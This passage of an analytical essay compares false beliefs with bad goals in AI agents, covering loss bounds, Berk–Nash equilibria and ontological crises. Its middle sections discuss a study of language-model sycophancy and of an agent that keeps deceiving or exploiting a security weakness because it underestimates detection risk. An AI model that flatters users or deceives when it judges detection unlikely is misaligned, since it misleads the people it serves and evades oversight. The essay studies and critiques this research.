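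The general form also makes it possible to compare the utility lost through a false belief with the utility lost through a wrong goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) defines agents with each kind of error. Each agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, with discount factor $\gamma$, so its total discounted utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A belief $\rho$ gives the probability of each next observation after any history $h$ and action $a$.

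An agent is *$\varepsilon$-misaligned* if its utility function $u$ differs from the correct one, $u^*$, by at most $\varepsilon$ at any history:

$$\sup_{h}\,|u(h)-u^*(h)|=\varepsilon.$$

An agent is *$\varepsilon$-ignorant* if its belief never misplaces more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability:

$$\|\rho(\cdot\mid h,a)-\rho^*(\cdot\mid h,a)\|_{TV}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }h\text{ and }a.$$

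The subscript stands for total variation, the same measure of misplaced probability as in the lemma. In this vocabulary, the pizza drone that mistakes a road for a yard is ignorant but not misaligned. A harmful goal that rests on a false belief does not make an agent misaligned.

Assuming that the agent otherwise plans perfectly, Tětek and colleagues prove that its loss is at most

$$\text{misaligned: }\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\qquad\qquad\text{ignorant: }\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

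The second expression is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound for discounted rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent can obtain a total discounted reward of at most 100. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, it loses at most 2 through misalignment and at most 99.5 through ignorance. The ignorance bound is less exact, but the true worst case is at least half of it. Errors that vary at random from step to step do less harm, though in unfavourable environments the expected losses are about 0.5 from misalignment and 11 from ignorance.

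The comparison shows that small errors of belief compound over time in a way that small errors of utility do not, but it doesn't follow that false beliefs are more dangerous than bad goals. The two $\varepsilon$s measure different things, one an amount of utility and the other a share of probability. An agent with a 1% error in its utility function also wants almost the right thing everywhere, which is not true of a drone sent out with a bomb.

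The paper is mainly about agents that can modify themselves, and among these the ignorant agent does comparatively well. A perfect planner with slightly wrong beliefs or utilities never makes a change that looks bad to it, so being able to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss. But if an agent's *choices* may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, its loss can reach $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ after $t$ steps. With the same numbers, it could lose everything within about 920 steps. For an agent with several of these faults, the worst-case bounds add up. All these results assume that no human corrects the agent.

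### The same gap as two diagrams

A world-model can also be wrong about which things depend on which. Influence diagrams, which have nodes for chance variables, decisions and utilities, make such errors visible. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) uses solid arrows to show what a chance variable or utility depends on, and dotted arrows into a decision to show what the agent observes before it chooses.

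Suppose the drone can read which edition of the map it has. The label in last year's edition leads to a spot where there is now a highway, while the label in this year's edition leads to the customer's yard. The drone's world-model does not connect the edition to the place.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Objective process:}\quad&\text{edition}\longrightarrow\text{place}\longrightarrow\text{value}\longleftarrow\text{drop}\\
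\text{World-model:}\quad&\text{edition}\phantom{\;\longrightarrow\;}\text{place}\longrightarrow\text{value}\longleftarrow\text{drop}
\end{aligned}
$$

Both diagrams also have a dotted arrow from "edition" to "drop", marking a link that the drone's model lacks. The drone sees that its map is last year's but remains 99.9% sure that the drop location is the yard. Changing the numbers in its model would not help, because without that link, information about the edition cannot affect its belief about the location.

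*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes how to predict the actions of an agent with false beliefs. The modeller first solves the agent's own diagram to find its decision rule, then inserts that rule into her own model of the world. Solving the drone's diagram gives the rule "drop, whatever the edition". If one map in twenty is last year's and the new edition always leads to a yard, the average objective value of this rule is $0.95\times10+0.05\times(-200)=-0.5$. A drone whose diagram included the missing arrow would return home whenever it held the old map and would average 9.5. The two drones have the same utility function and observations, so the arrow accounts for the whole difference.

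A believed diagram can also include an arrow that the actual one lacks. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm's diagram has an arrow from advertising to sales, and its goal of running the campaign depends on that arrow. In the actual diagram, the season may be driving both. To find the effect of an action in a causal diagram, one removes every arrow into the action, sets the action to a chosen value and recalculates what follows from it. If the firm's customers would have come anyway, cancelling the campaign lowers sales in the firm's diagram but leaves them unchanged in the actual one.

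An arrow that makes no difference in the actual world can still matter in the agent's model. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) considers actions that have no effect on some variable. The modeller can safely omit the arrow between the action and that variable from the true diagram. But when the agent's diagram omits it too, the beliefs the agent forms from data can depend on how it usually acts.

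### Choices that depend on what a belief says

In all these models the agent chooses what looks best given its beliefs, but a machine can also have beliefs and act well without choosing this way. Rakow (2022) formalises this distinction in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* ("doxastic" means relating to belief). Her model has no probabilities. A belief is a set of alternative realities, each made up of a possible world and the states the system might now be in within that world. A belief-formation function turns the system's observations and built-in knowledge into such a set, which need not include the actual world.

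Her example is a car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Avoiding a collision has priority over making the turn. If the other car is fast, it will be out of the way in time and turning is safe, but if it is slow, the first car should drive straight on. The first car cannot observe speed directly, so it uses a rule that red cars are fast and blue ones slow, and a colour sensor that swaps the two colours at a distance.

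The car therefore starts with a false belief, but the belief does no harm because both plans begin with driving one step forward. The sensor works correctly at close range, so the car corrects its belief before it must decide whether to turn.

Rakow then supposes that the sensor always swaps the colours. An engineer could still make the car drive safely by programming it to turn whenever it believes that the other car is slow, because the two errors cancel out. But according to the car's beliefs, each of those turns should end in a collision. Rakow calls a system that follows such rules *automatic*. Repairing the sensor would be dangerous, because the car would then correctly identify slow cars and turn in front of them.

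An *autonomous-decisive* system must meet two conditions. First, each action must be part of a strategy that no other strategy beats in any reality the system considers possible, and the action must be the same in all of those realities. Second, the system's behaviour in the actual world must be at least as good as the best anyone could achieve with the same observations. The automatic car fails the first condition. A car that trusts the faulty sensor and acts on its beliefs fails the second, since it turns in front of slow cars and waits for fast ones. A car that is unsure where it started may also fail the first, because it should turn now in one reality and drive on in another.

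Rakow proves that, given a world, a list of goals and a set of possible beliefs, an algorithm can determine whether suitable beliefs and a suitable strategy exist, and can construct them if they do. The beliefs only have to lead to good choices, so they may simplify or even misdescribe the world, provided that the errors don't affect what the system should do.

### Who supplies the actual world?

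The person who writes down the objective process can also be wrong. Foxabbott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can read their "ground truth" diagram as the modeller's own beliefs. Rakow treats the world in her model as the truth during design and leaves differences between it and the real world to later stages of development. If the drone's operator relies on the same faulty map, she will calculate 9.79 for both values and find no problem.

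The modeller must also decide how much the objective process should take into account. Suppose that maps mislabel one address in a thousand. Over all deliveries, the drone's 99.9% confidence is exactly right, and dropping is worth 9.79 on average. At this address, which is mislabelled, dropping is worth −200. The drone has a sound belief and bad luck if the objective process covers all deliveries, but a false belief if it covers only this one. Either choice is legitimate, but switching between them can make the error appear or disappear.

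The modeller also chooses where to draw the line between utility and belief. The calculation above gives the drone a utility function over places, so a pizza on a road scores −200 whatever the drone observes. But Levine describes another way to model agents, in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. A modeller could define the drone's goal as a position reading that matches the label and a pizza that has left its grip. The drone achieves both over the highway. Its subjective and objective values are then equal, so it has made no mistake that lowers its utility, and the flight counts as the successful pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

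Economists usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming an agreed model of the world and inferring preferences from choices. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) notes this practice but instead sets out to identify the agent's model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) cites a theorem by which behavioural data can reveal both utility and beliefs, but such theorems hold only for agents that satisfy their axioms. The drone's single decision does not reveal its utility or its beliefs. A drone that was certain the pizza would land on the road, and valued that outcome at 9.79, would have let go at the same moment, and a better map would not have stopped it.

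## Why experience can leave a false belief in place

An agent that acts repeatedly sees the result each time, and this evidence often corrects its false beliefs. But the agent's own actions determine what evidence it gets, and it can only learn a model that it is able to consider. Its actions produce data, it comes to favour whichever of its models fits the data best, and it uses that model to choose its next action. A false belief can survive in this loop indefinitely, even if the agent updates perfectly on every observation.

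### The best of the wrong models

Let $\theta$ label the models an agent considers. After action $a$, consequence $y$ has actual probability $Q(y\mid a)$, while model $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y\mid a)$. As before, the agent's models are misspecified if they do not include $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model approximates the truth, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For an agent that takes action $a$ a share $\pi(a)$ of the time, the average divergence is

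$$K(\pi,\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_y Q(y\mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid a)}{Q_\theta(y\mid a)}.$$

The models with the smallest $K$ form the *KL-minimising set*, $\Theta^*(\pi)$. The agent's own behaviour determines the weights, so a change in behaviour can change which models fit best. An action the agent never takes has zero weight.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why this is the right measure for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. After $t$ observations, the odds of model $\theta_1$ against model $\theta_2$ are roughly the initial odds multiplied by

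$$e^{\,t\,[K(\pi,\theta_2)-K(\pi,\theta_1)]}.$$

If the two divergences differ by only 0.01, a thousand observations multiply the odds by about 22,000. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of its best-fitting model, even if that model fits badly, because Bayes' rule compares only the models the agent already has.

### Behaviour that supports its own beliefs

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour $\pi$ for which some belief gives weight only to models in $\Theta^*(\pi)$ and makes every action the agent takes optimal. In a game, this must hold for every player. Nash equilibrium also requires actions to be optimal given beliefs, but it requires those beliefs to be correct. The name also refers to Berk, who in 1966 described what Bayesian learners come to believe when all their models are wrong.

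In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, offers praise or criticism, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comment makes no difference. But in every model she considers, the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the comment and some noise. She mostly criticises students who did badly the first time, and on average they improve whatever she says. Those she praises did well the first time and tend to get worse. She concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

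The instructor's payoff also falls when she is insincere, in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If the loss is 1.81 times that distance, Esponda and Pouzo's formula implies that she criticises everyone who scores less than one standard deviation above the average, or 84% of students. She believes that praise lowers the next score by about 1.5 standard deviations. Teaching more students won't change her mind, because her belief will keep fitting their results as well as any other model she can consider.

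A lasting error need not lead to a worse decision, though. Suppose two workers face a progressive income tax. One assumes the tax is a fixed share of income, so she learns her average tax rate. This is lower than the rate on her next dollar, so she works more than she would if she understood the tax. The other assumes the tax is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of income. She is also wrong, but under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions she learns the right rate for incomes around her own and works exactly the right amount.

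Most of this literature takes the agents' wrong models as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) instead examines when such models would persist in a society that also contains rational agents, by comparing the agents' objective payoffs.

### What the theorems guarantee

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume finitely many actions, states and consequences, and predicted probabilities that vary continuously over a closed and bounded set of parameters. They also rule out sets of models that all treat some possible event as impossible.

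The equilibrium may require the agent to alternate between actions. In one example, a monopolist sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and only 2 units at a price of 10, so it earns an average of 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist believes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but it doesn't consider the true line. If it always charges 2, its best-fitting line predicts that it would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits its sales predicts higher revenue at 2, so it lowers the price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that both prices earn the same.

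A second theorem shows that if players' behaviour settles down as they learn, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It assumes that players start with some weight on every part of their parameter sets, update by Bayes' rule, and choose what looks best for the current period, with small random shocks to their payoffs. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle down or that players can reach every equilibrium. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that the stable outcomes of many other learning processes with wrong models are also Berk–Nash equilibria, or a subset of them.

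*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) covers behaviour that never settles. Esponda and Pouzo call a set of actions *self-justified* if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of play within the set. The actions in the largest such set are *rationalizable*. They can be found by starting with all actions, deleting those that no best-fitting belief would support, and repeating this with the actions that remain. They show that every action a learning player takes infinitely often is rationalizable, whether or not behaviour converges. If only one action is rationalizable, the player's behaviour converges to it with probability one.

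An agent is guaranteed to eventually stop taking an action outside the set, but it may also stop taking an action inside it.

An agent can also stay wrong without being misspecified. If its models include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent's beliefs exactly match everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it never takes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, however poor. Trying a neglected action can correct a false belief about it, but may not correct an error caused by misspecification. The instructor, for example, praises some students and criticises others, and still draws the wrong conclusion about both.

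### An assistant that learns to agree

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, an assistant either agrees or gives an honest correction. Its utility is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. The assistant believes that users approve of agreement with probability $\theta$ and of honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot consider that users might approve of both or neither.

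Suppose, purely for illustration, that users approve of 70% of agreeing answers and 90% of honest ones. These add up to 160%, so no value of $\theta$ is right. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers in which the assistant agrees. To the assistant, approval of an agreeing answer and disapproval of an honest one are equally good evidence that users want agreement, and each has probability $\theta$. Together they make up the following share of its experience:

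$$\theta^*=0.7\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.6\,\pi.$$

This is also the best-fitting value of $\theta$. Apart from terms that do not involve $\theta$, the divergence is

$$K(\pi,\theta)=-\theta^*\ln\theta-(1-\theta^*)\ln(1-\theta),$$

which is smallest at $\theta=\theta^*$. The assistant prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above one half, which happens when $\pi$ is above two thirds.

| Share of agreeing answers | Believed approval of agreement | Believed approval of honesty | Preferred action |
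|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | Be honest |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | Be honest |
| 80% | 58% | 42% | Agree |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | Agree |

Always agreeing and always being honest are both equilibria. Agreeing exactly two thirds of the time is also an equilibrium, but small departures from it tend to grow. An assistant that always agrees expects 70% approval and gets it. Its shortfall is zero, so nothing in its experience suggests a mistake, even though being honest would raise its approval by 20 percentage points.

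An assistant that estimated the two probabilities separately could also keep a false belief if it never tried honesty, but a few honest answers would probably correct it. In the row for 80%, the assistant with the misspecified model gives an honest answer one time in five, and users approve of nine tenths of those answers. It still concludes that honesty is less likely to win approval, because its model treats approved agreeing answers as evidence against honesty, and there are far more of them.

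If users usually disapprove of both kinds of answer, the assistant keeps switching between them. Suppose users approve of 20% of agreeing answers and 40% of honest ones, so that $\theta^*=0.2\,\pi+0.6\,(1-\pi)$. When the assistant has always agreed, its belief is 0.2, so it expects 80% approval for honesty and switches. When it has always been honest, its belief is 0.6, so it expects 60% approval for agreeing and switches back.

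Xu and colleagues say that no Berk–Nash equilibrium exists in such cases, but this is true only if the assistant must always choose the same action. If it agrees a quarter of the time, $\theta^*$ is exactly one half, and the assistant is indifferent between agreeing and being honest. This is the mixed equilibrium that the existence theorem guarantees. An assistant that remembered its whole history would approach this rate of agreement, since it would agree whenever its past rate was below a quarter and be honest whenever it was above.

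Xu and colleagues apply the same model to hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. They replace agreement with fluent falsehood and honesty with truth, and the mathematics stays the same.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from a false belief

In this model, honesty is the only rationalizable action if users approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeing answers less than half the time. At all other approval rates, Xu and colleagues regard the assistant as at risk. Their comparison with a correctly specified assistant, which knows both approval rates, shows that the false belief causes only part of that risk.

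| What users approve of more than half the time | Misspecified assistant | Correctly specified assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Only honesty | Honest | Honest |
| Only agreement | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both | Either behaviour can sustain itself | Whichever users approve of more |
| Neither | Switches between them | Whichever users approve of more |

If every pair of probabilities counts equally, the at-risk region covers three quarters of all pairs. In two thirds of that region, users approve of agreement more often than of honesty, so an assistant with a correct model would agree too. The false belief can cause sycophancy only in the remaining third.

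If users approve of 70% of honest answers and 90% of agreeing ones, correcting the assistant's belief gives it no reason to become honest. By the correction test, then, the fault is in the reward, or in an assistant whose final goal is approval. The false belief can even help here, because an assistant that starts out honest with a misspecified model will stay honest, while a better-informed one will flatter its users.

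### A losing risk the agent keeps taking

An agent can also keep a false belief despite constant disappointment. In Xu and colleagues' second model, an agent chooses between a safe, honest action and a deceptive one that pays more unless somebody catches it. Suppose, again for illustration, that successful deception is worth 10, honesty 5 and getting caught −20. If the agent believes that the risk of getting caught is $q$, it expects deception to be worth

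$$10(1-q)-20q=10-30q.$$

Deception is worth more than 5 on average whenever $q$ is below one sixth, the *critical risk*. The actual risk is 0.4, so deception is worth −2 and the agent should be honest. But its models only allow risks between 0.05 and 0.15. Its estimate rises each time someone catches it, until it reaches 0.15, the closest allowed value to the truth. At that risk deception seems to be worth 5.5, so the agent keeps deceiving. Its shortfall is 7.5 and its loss is 7.

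The evidence against the agent's belief keeps growing. After 100 attempts, its record will typically be about 90 million times as probable under the true risk of 0.4 as under the best of its hypotheses. The agent never makes that comparison, because 0.4 is not among those hypotheses.

Conversely, an agent whose beliefs all lie above the critical risk is always honest, even if nobody would ever catch it lying, and it never collects the evidence that could show it is too cautious. Xu and colleagues propose building agents with such beliefs.

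If the range includes values on both sides of the critical risk, say from 0.05 to 0.5, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. Deception is still rationalizable, because an agent that has never tried it may believe the risk is only 0.05. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment". But an agent that kept trying deception and remembered the results would learn that the risk is 0.4 and stop, so a rationalizable action need not persist.

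They also claim that deception depends on the agent's range of beliefs and not on the size of the penalty. That does not follow from their model, in which the agent knows the payoffs. If the penalty for getting caught were 24 instead of 20, the critical risk would fall to about 0.147. That is below the agent's estimate of 0.15, so the larger penalty would deter it, but catching it more often would not.

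### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions in all.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user asserts something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chooses whether to agree or correct the user. It then receives a score of 0 or 1. The prompt describes the task as a reinforcement learning experiment in which the goal is to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". It also includes the model's last 10 questions, choices and scores, with an instruction to look at this history to see what actually earns rewards.

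The researchers varied the probabilities of a reward for agreeing and for correcting across a 10-by-10 grid. At each point they ran 10 trials of 50 steps. They measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched between consecutive answers in the last fifth of each trial.

The rates appear in charts, without a table of exact figures. For all six language models, the median rate of agreement was near zero when only honesty usually earned a reward, and close to 100% when only agreement usually did. Results varied much more when both or neither usually earned a reward, and median switching rates were highest when neither did. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0.1, and a repetition at 0.5 gave similar patterns.

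The second experiment offered a choice between reporting a security weakness, for a guaranteed reward of 10, and exploiting it. Exploiting it gave a reward of 100 if the model escaped detection and -100 if it was detected, so the critical risk was 0.45. The researchers varied the actual risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and again ran 10 trials of 50 steps for each condition, with a history of 10 steps. They measured exploitation over the last 40% of each trial.

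Here, the prompts set the language model's beliefs about the risk of detection. In one, the model was an optimistic hacker who put the risk below 10% and rarely changed that estimate, even after failures. It exploited the weakness nearly 100% of the time, even as detection became certain. In another, the model was a cautious researcher who put the risk above 90%, and it almost never exploited the weakness, even at zero risk. In a third, the model had to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Its exploitation rate fell as the risk rose, but often stayed above zero past the critical point.

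### Other explanations for the results

The first experiment fits Xu and colleagues' theory, but it does not show that the language models believed the two approval rates add up to one. A learner could instead estimate the rates separately from its last 10 answers and assume 50% for any action it has not tried recently. Such a learner tends to stay with its current action if both true rates are above 50%, keeps switching if both are below 50%, and settles on the better action if only one is above 50%. This produces the same four patterns as the experiment, but the cause is a short memory and too little experimentation.

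Giving the assistant a made-up history of answers and rewards could distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose its last 10 answers include eight agreements, six of them rewarded, and two honest corrections, both rewarded. Under Xu and colleagues' model, the best-fitting $\theta$ is 0.6, so the assistant should agree. A learner that keeps separate estimates would put the reward rate at 75% for agreement and 100% for honesty, so it should be honest. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

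Their comparison across all six models also groups every grid point where both rewards are likely. Agreement earns more at about half of these points and honesty at the rest. Even a perfectly informed agent would agree at some and be honest at others, so the wide spread of results is weak evidence that the models got stuck. Results for the individual points where honesty earned more would be stronger evidence, especially if the final behaviour depended on how the trial began. Xu and colleagues chart individual grid points only for Qwen2.5-72B.

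Obedience to the prompt is enough to explain the two extreme results in the second experiment. The researchers told one version not to learn from failure, and it didn't. They told the cautious version that safety was its highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its belief. The experiment shows that a prompt can make a language model disregard evidence about risk, but it doesn't show that the model's own set of hypotheses is limited. The short history may also explain why the third version kept taking risks, since after 10 honest steps the history no longer contained any earlier failures.

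That short history is a more general problem for the comparison with Bayesian learning. Xu and colleagues rely on *in-context learning*, in which a language model adapts to the text in its prompt while the numbers set by its training stay fixed. They cite research that describes this as implicit Bayesian inference. But the theorems concern beliefs that concentrate as evidence accumulates without limit, and here there are never more than 10 observations.

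Such a short memory can undo the trap. Suppose the illustrative assistant, whose users approve of 70% of agreeing answers and 90% of honest ones, remembers only its last 10 answers, all agreeing. There is about a 5% chance that users approved of four or fewer, a record bad enough to make it try honesty. Once it has 10 honest answers in memory, the chance of a record bad enough to send it back to agreement is about one in 7,000. The assistant would therefore eventually switch to honesty and rarely switch back.

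In-context learning is a reasonable stand-in for how an assistant adjusts within a conversation, but a weaker one for training, where developers use people's ratings to change the language model itself over many examples. If the sycophancy of deployed assistants comes from training, testing the theory would require training language models under different approval rates and then checking what they predict for the answers they have stopped giving.

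## Goals stated in concepts that do not fit the world

The drone and the insulin robot were wrong about which state the world was in, but the world did contain yards, roads and fridges. An agent can also be wrong about what kinds of things exist. Suppose its final goal is to have as many atoms as possible in a sealed tank, and it believes atoms are the indivisible pieces that make up all matter. It then learns that chemists' atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Whether it should now split a uranium atom depends on what "atom" means in its goal. If the word means the chemist's unit, splitting one atom gives two, which helps. If it means the pieces that make up everything else, the tank holds as many as before. If an atom must be both a chemical unit and indivisible, there are no atoms, and no action brings the agent closer to its goal.

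The correction test gives no answer here. It requires replacing the false belief while keeping the final goal the same, but the agent stated its goal in terms of the false belief. The formal model also fails, because this utility function assigns no number to anything that actually happens. Until someone translates the function into concepts that fit the world, the objective value of the agent's plan is undefined, and so are its shortfall and loss.

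### Carrying the old utility across

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this mismatch an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the agent's model of its environment and what that environment contains. In the paper's example, an agent whose model is based on classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, the goal may refer to atoms that the new model doesn't include.

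Defining the utility function over the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings mean the same thing under any model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the environment, and a reading is only a proxy for it that the agent might learn to manipulate. He looks for a way to translate the utility function automatically.

His models are POMDPs with finitely many states. The matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities for action $x$, and the matrix $A$ holds the observation probabilities. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. A map $\phi$ assigns to every new state a probability distribution over old states, and a new state is then worth the average utility of the old states it maps to:

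$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s').$$

The remaining task is to choose $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labelled the states. If the models are nearly identical, $\phi$ should be nearly a relabelling. He adds a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. It should get almost what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore chooses the maps that minimise

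$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, added up over the starting states.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. A simple search found several locally best solutions. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the matching end, the places next to the ends mapped to their old counterparts, and the middle place split about evenly between the two old interior places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. But this is an easy case, because both old interior places were worth nothing to the agent and so it made no difference how the middle one split.

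### A plant that is neither alive nor dead

The split does matter when the old states have different utilities. For example, a hypothetical gardening agent might think every plant is either alive, which is worth 1, or dead, which is worth 0, and then discover that plants can be dormant.

| State | Has green leaves | Alive a week after watering |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 90% | 90% |
| Dormant (new) | 10% | 90% |
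| Dead | 10% | 0% |

A dormant plant looks like a dead one but responds to water like a living one. Let the two familiar states map to themselves, and let the dormant state map to "alive" with probability $\alpha$, so that a dormant plant is worth $\alpha$. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation below uses only part of de Blanc's criterion and checks how well the old model, after translation, predicts leaves and the effect of watering. For a dormant plant it predicts leaves with probability $0.1+0.8\alpha$, which is right only if $\alpha=0$. It predicts recovery with probability $0.9\alpha$, which is right only if $\alpha=1$. The total divergence is

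$$\underbrace{0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.8\alpha}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9-0.8\alpha}}_{\text{leaves}}\;+\;\underbrace{0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9\alpha}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-0.9\alpha}}_{\text{watering}}$$

and it is smallest when $\alpha$ is about 0.56. That answer depends on counting the two errors equally.

| Weighting | Value of one dormant plant | Value of two |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves count double | 0.40 | 0.8 |
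| Equal | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Watering counts double | 0.71 | 1.4 |

If the agent can save either one living plant or two dormant ones, its choice depends on the weighting, and no fact about plants favours one weighting over another. De Blanc's formula also has a separate term for each action, so an agent that could water with either a can or a hose would count the watering error twice. Buying a hose would raise the value it puts on dormant plants from 0.56 to 0.71.

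De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large models, and offers it as a starting point for work on the question. It gives sensible results when the old and new models nearly match. In the garden example, the models match in one respect but differ in another, and the criterion cannot take into account why anyone wanted living plants.

### Wanting the ghosts to be happy

While de Blanc's agent revises its own model, John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar difficulty for an AI that tries to serve a person whose model differs from its own. People mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In a probabilistic model, these are *latent variables*. People also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just look that way. Someone who will never find out what happened to a friend who disappeared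 ten years ago may still hope that the friend is living happily.

An AI could try to learn such values by showing a person pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but she often fails to notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that she wants to keep mass killings out of the news. To avoid this mistake, it has to aim at what she values rather than at her estimate of it. This is a problem if she values the happiness of ghosts, because ghosts don't exist and she wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

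Wentworth's essay presents this as a dilemma. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly wherever her model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables that her utility function needs. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, her latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Observing her choices won't solve this problem, because they depend only on her estimates and provide no evidence about people whom her actions never affect.

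Wentworth accepts that the problem sometimes has no solution, as when a goal refers to ghosts or perpetual motion machines. He is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. The concept therefore captures a pattern that is useful to anyone making predictions.

### When two models must share a concept

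Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize that hope as a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

The theorem requires each agent's latent variable to account for everything that links the two parts. Once its value is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it:

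$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent. If it is, both parts carry the value of $\Lambda$, and anything they share must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable must determine $\Lambda$. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for the link between the parts. The guarantee then requires $\Lambda$ to be a function of $X_1$ alone. The same argument applies to $X_2$, which gives redundancy.

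Temperature is their standard example. If a gas is in equilibrium, an observer can determine its temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated chunks. Once the observer knows the temperature, learning the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the other. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal when it switched to quantum physics, provided that the new theory made the same predictions about the chunks and that the theory's own variables explained how the chunks were linked.

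The theorem still applies when redundancy is only approximate, as it is in the gas. Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of a thousand flips each. The second batch nearly settles whether most flips in the first were heads, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

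Levine calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express, but the conditions for them are demanding. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable alone and the two are independent given that quantity. Dormancy does not obviously qualify, since leaves alone do not reveal it. The agents must also already agree in their predictions about the two observables, so the guarantee covers only what the old model got right. But an ontological crisis often begins because the old model predicted something wrongly.

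A goal may not translate even when the concept it is stated in translates perfectly. Suppose Alice believes that a restless ghost makes the floorboards creak upstairs and the shutters rattle downstairs, while Bob thinks the wind does. They expect the same noises, either noise alone is enough to tell whether the ghost is restless (or, for Bob, whether the wind is strong), and nothing else connects the noises. "The ghost is restless" is then a natural latent, and Bob can translate it as "the wind is strong". But if Alice wants the ghost to be at peace, it is far from clear that an AI should fit draught excluders to satisfy that goal.

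### Outcomes the agent had never considered

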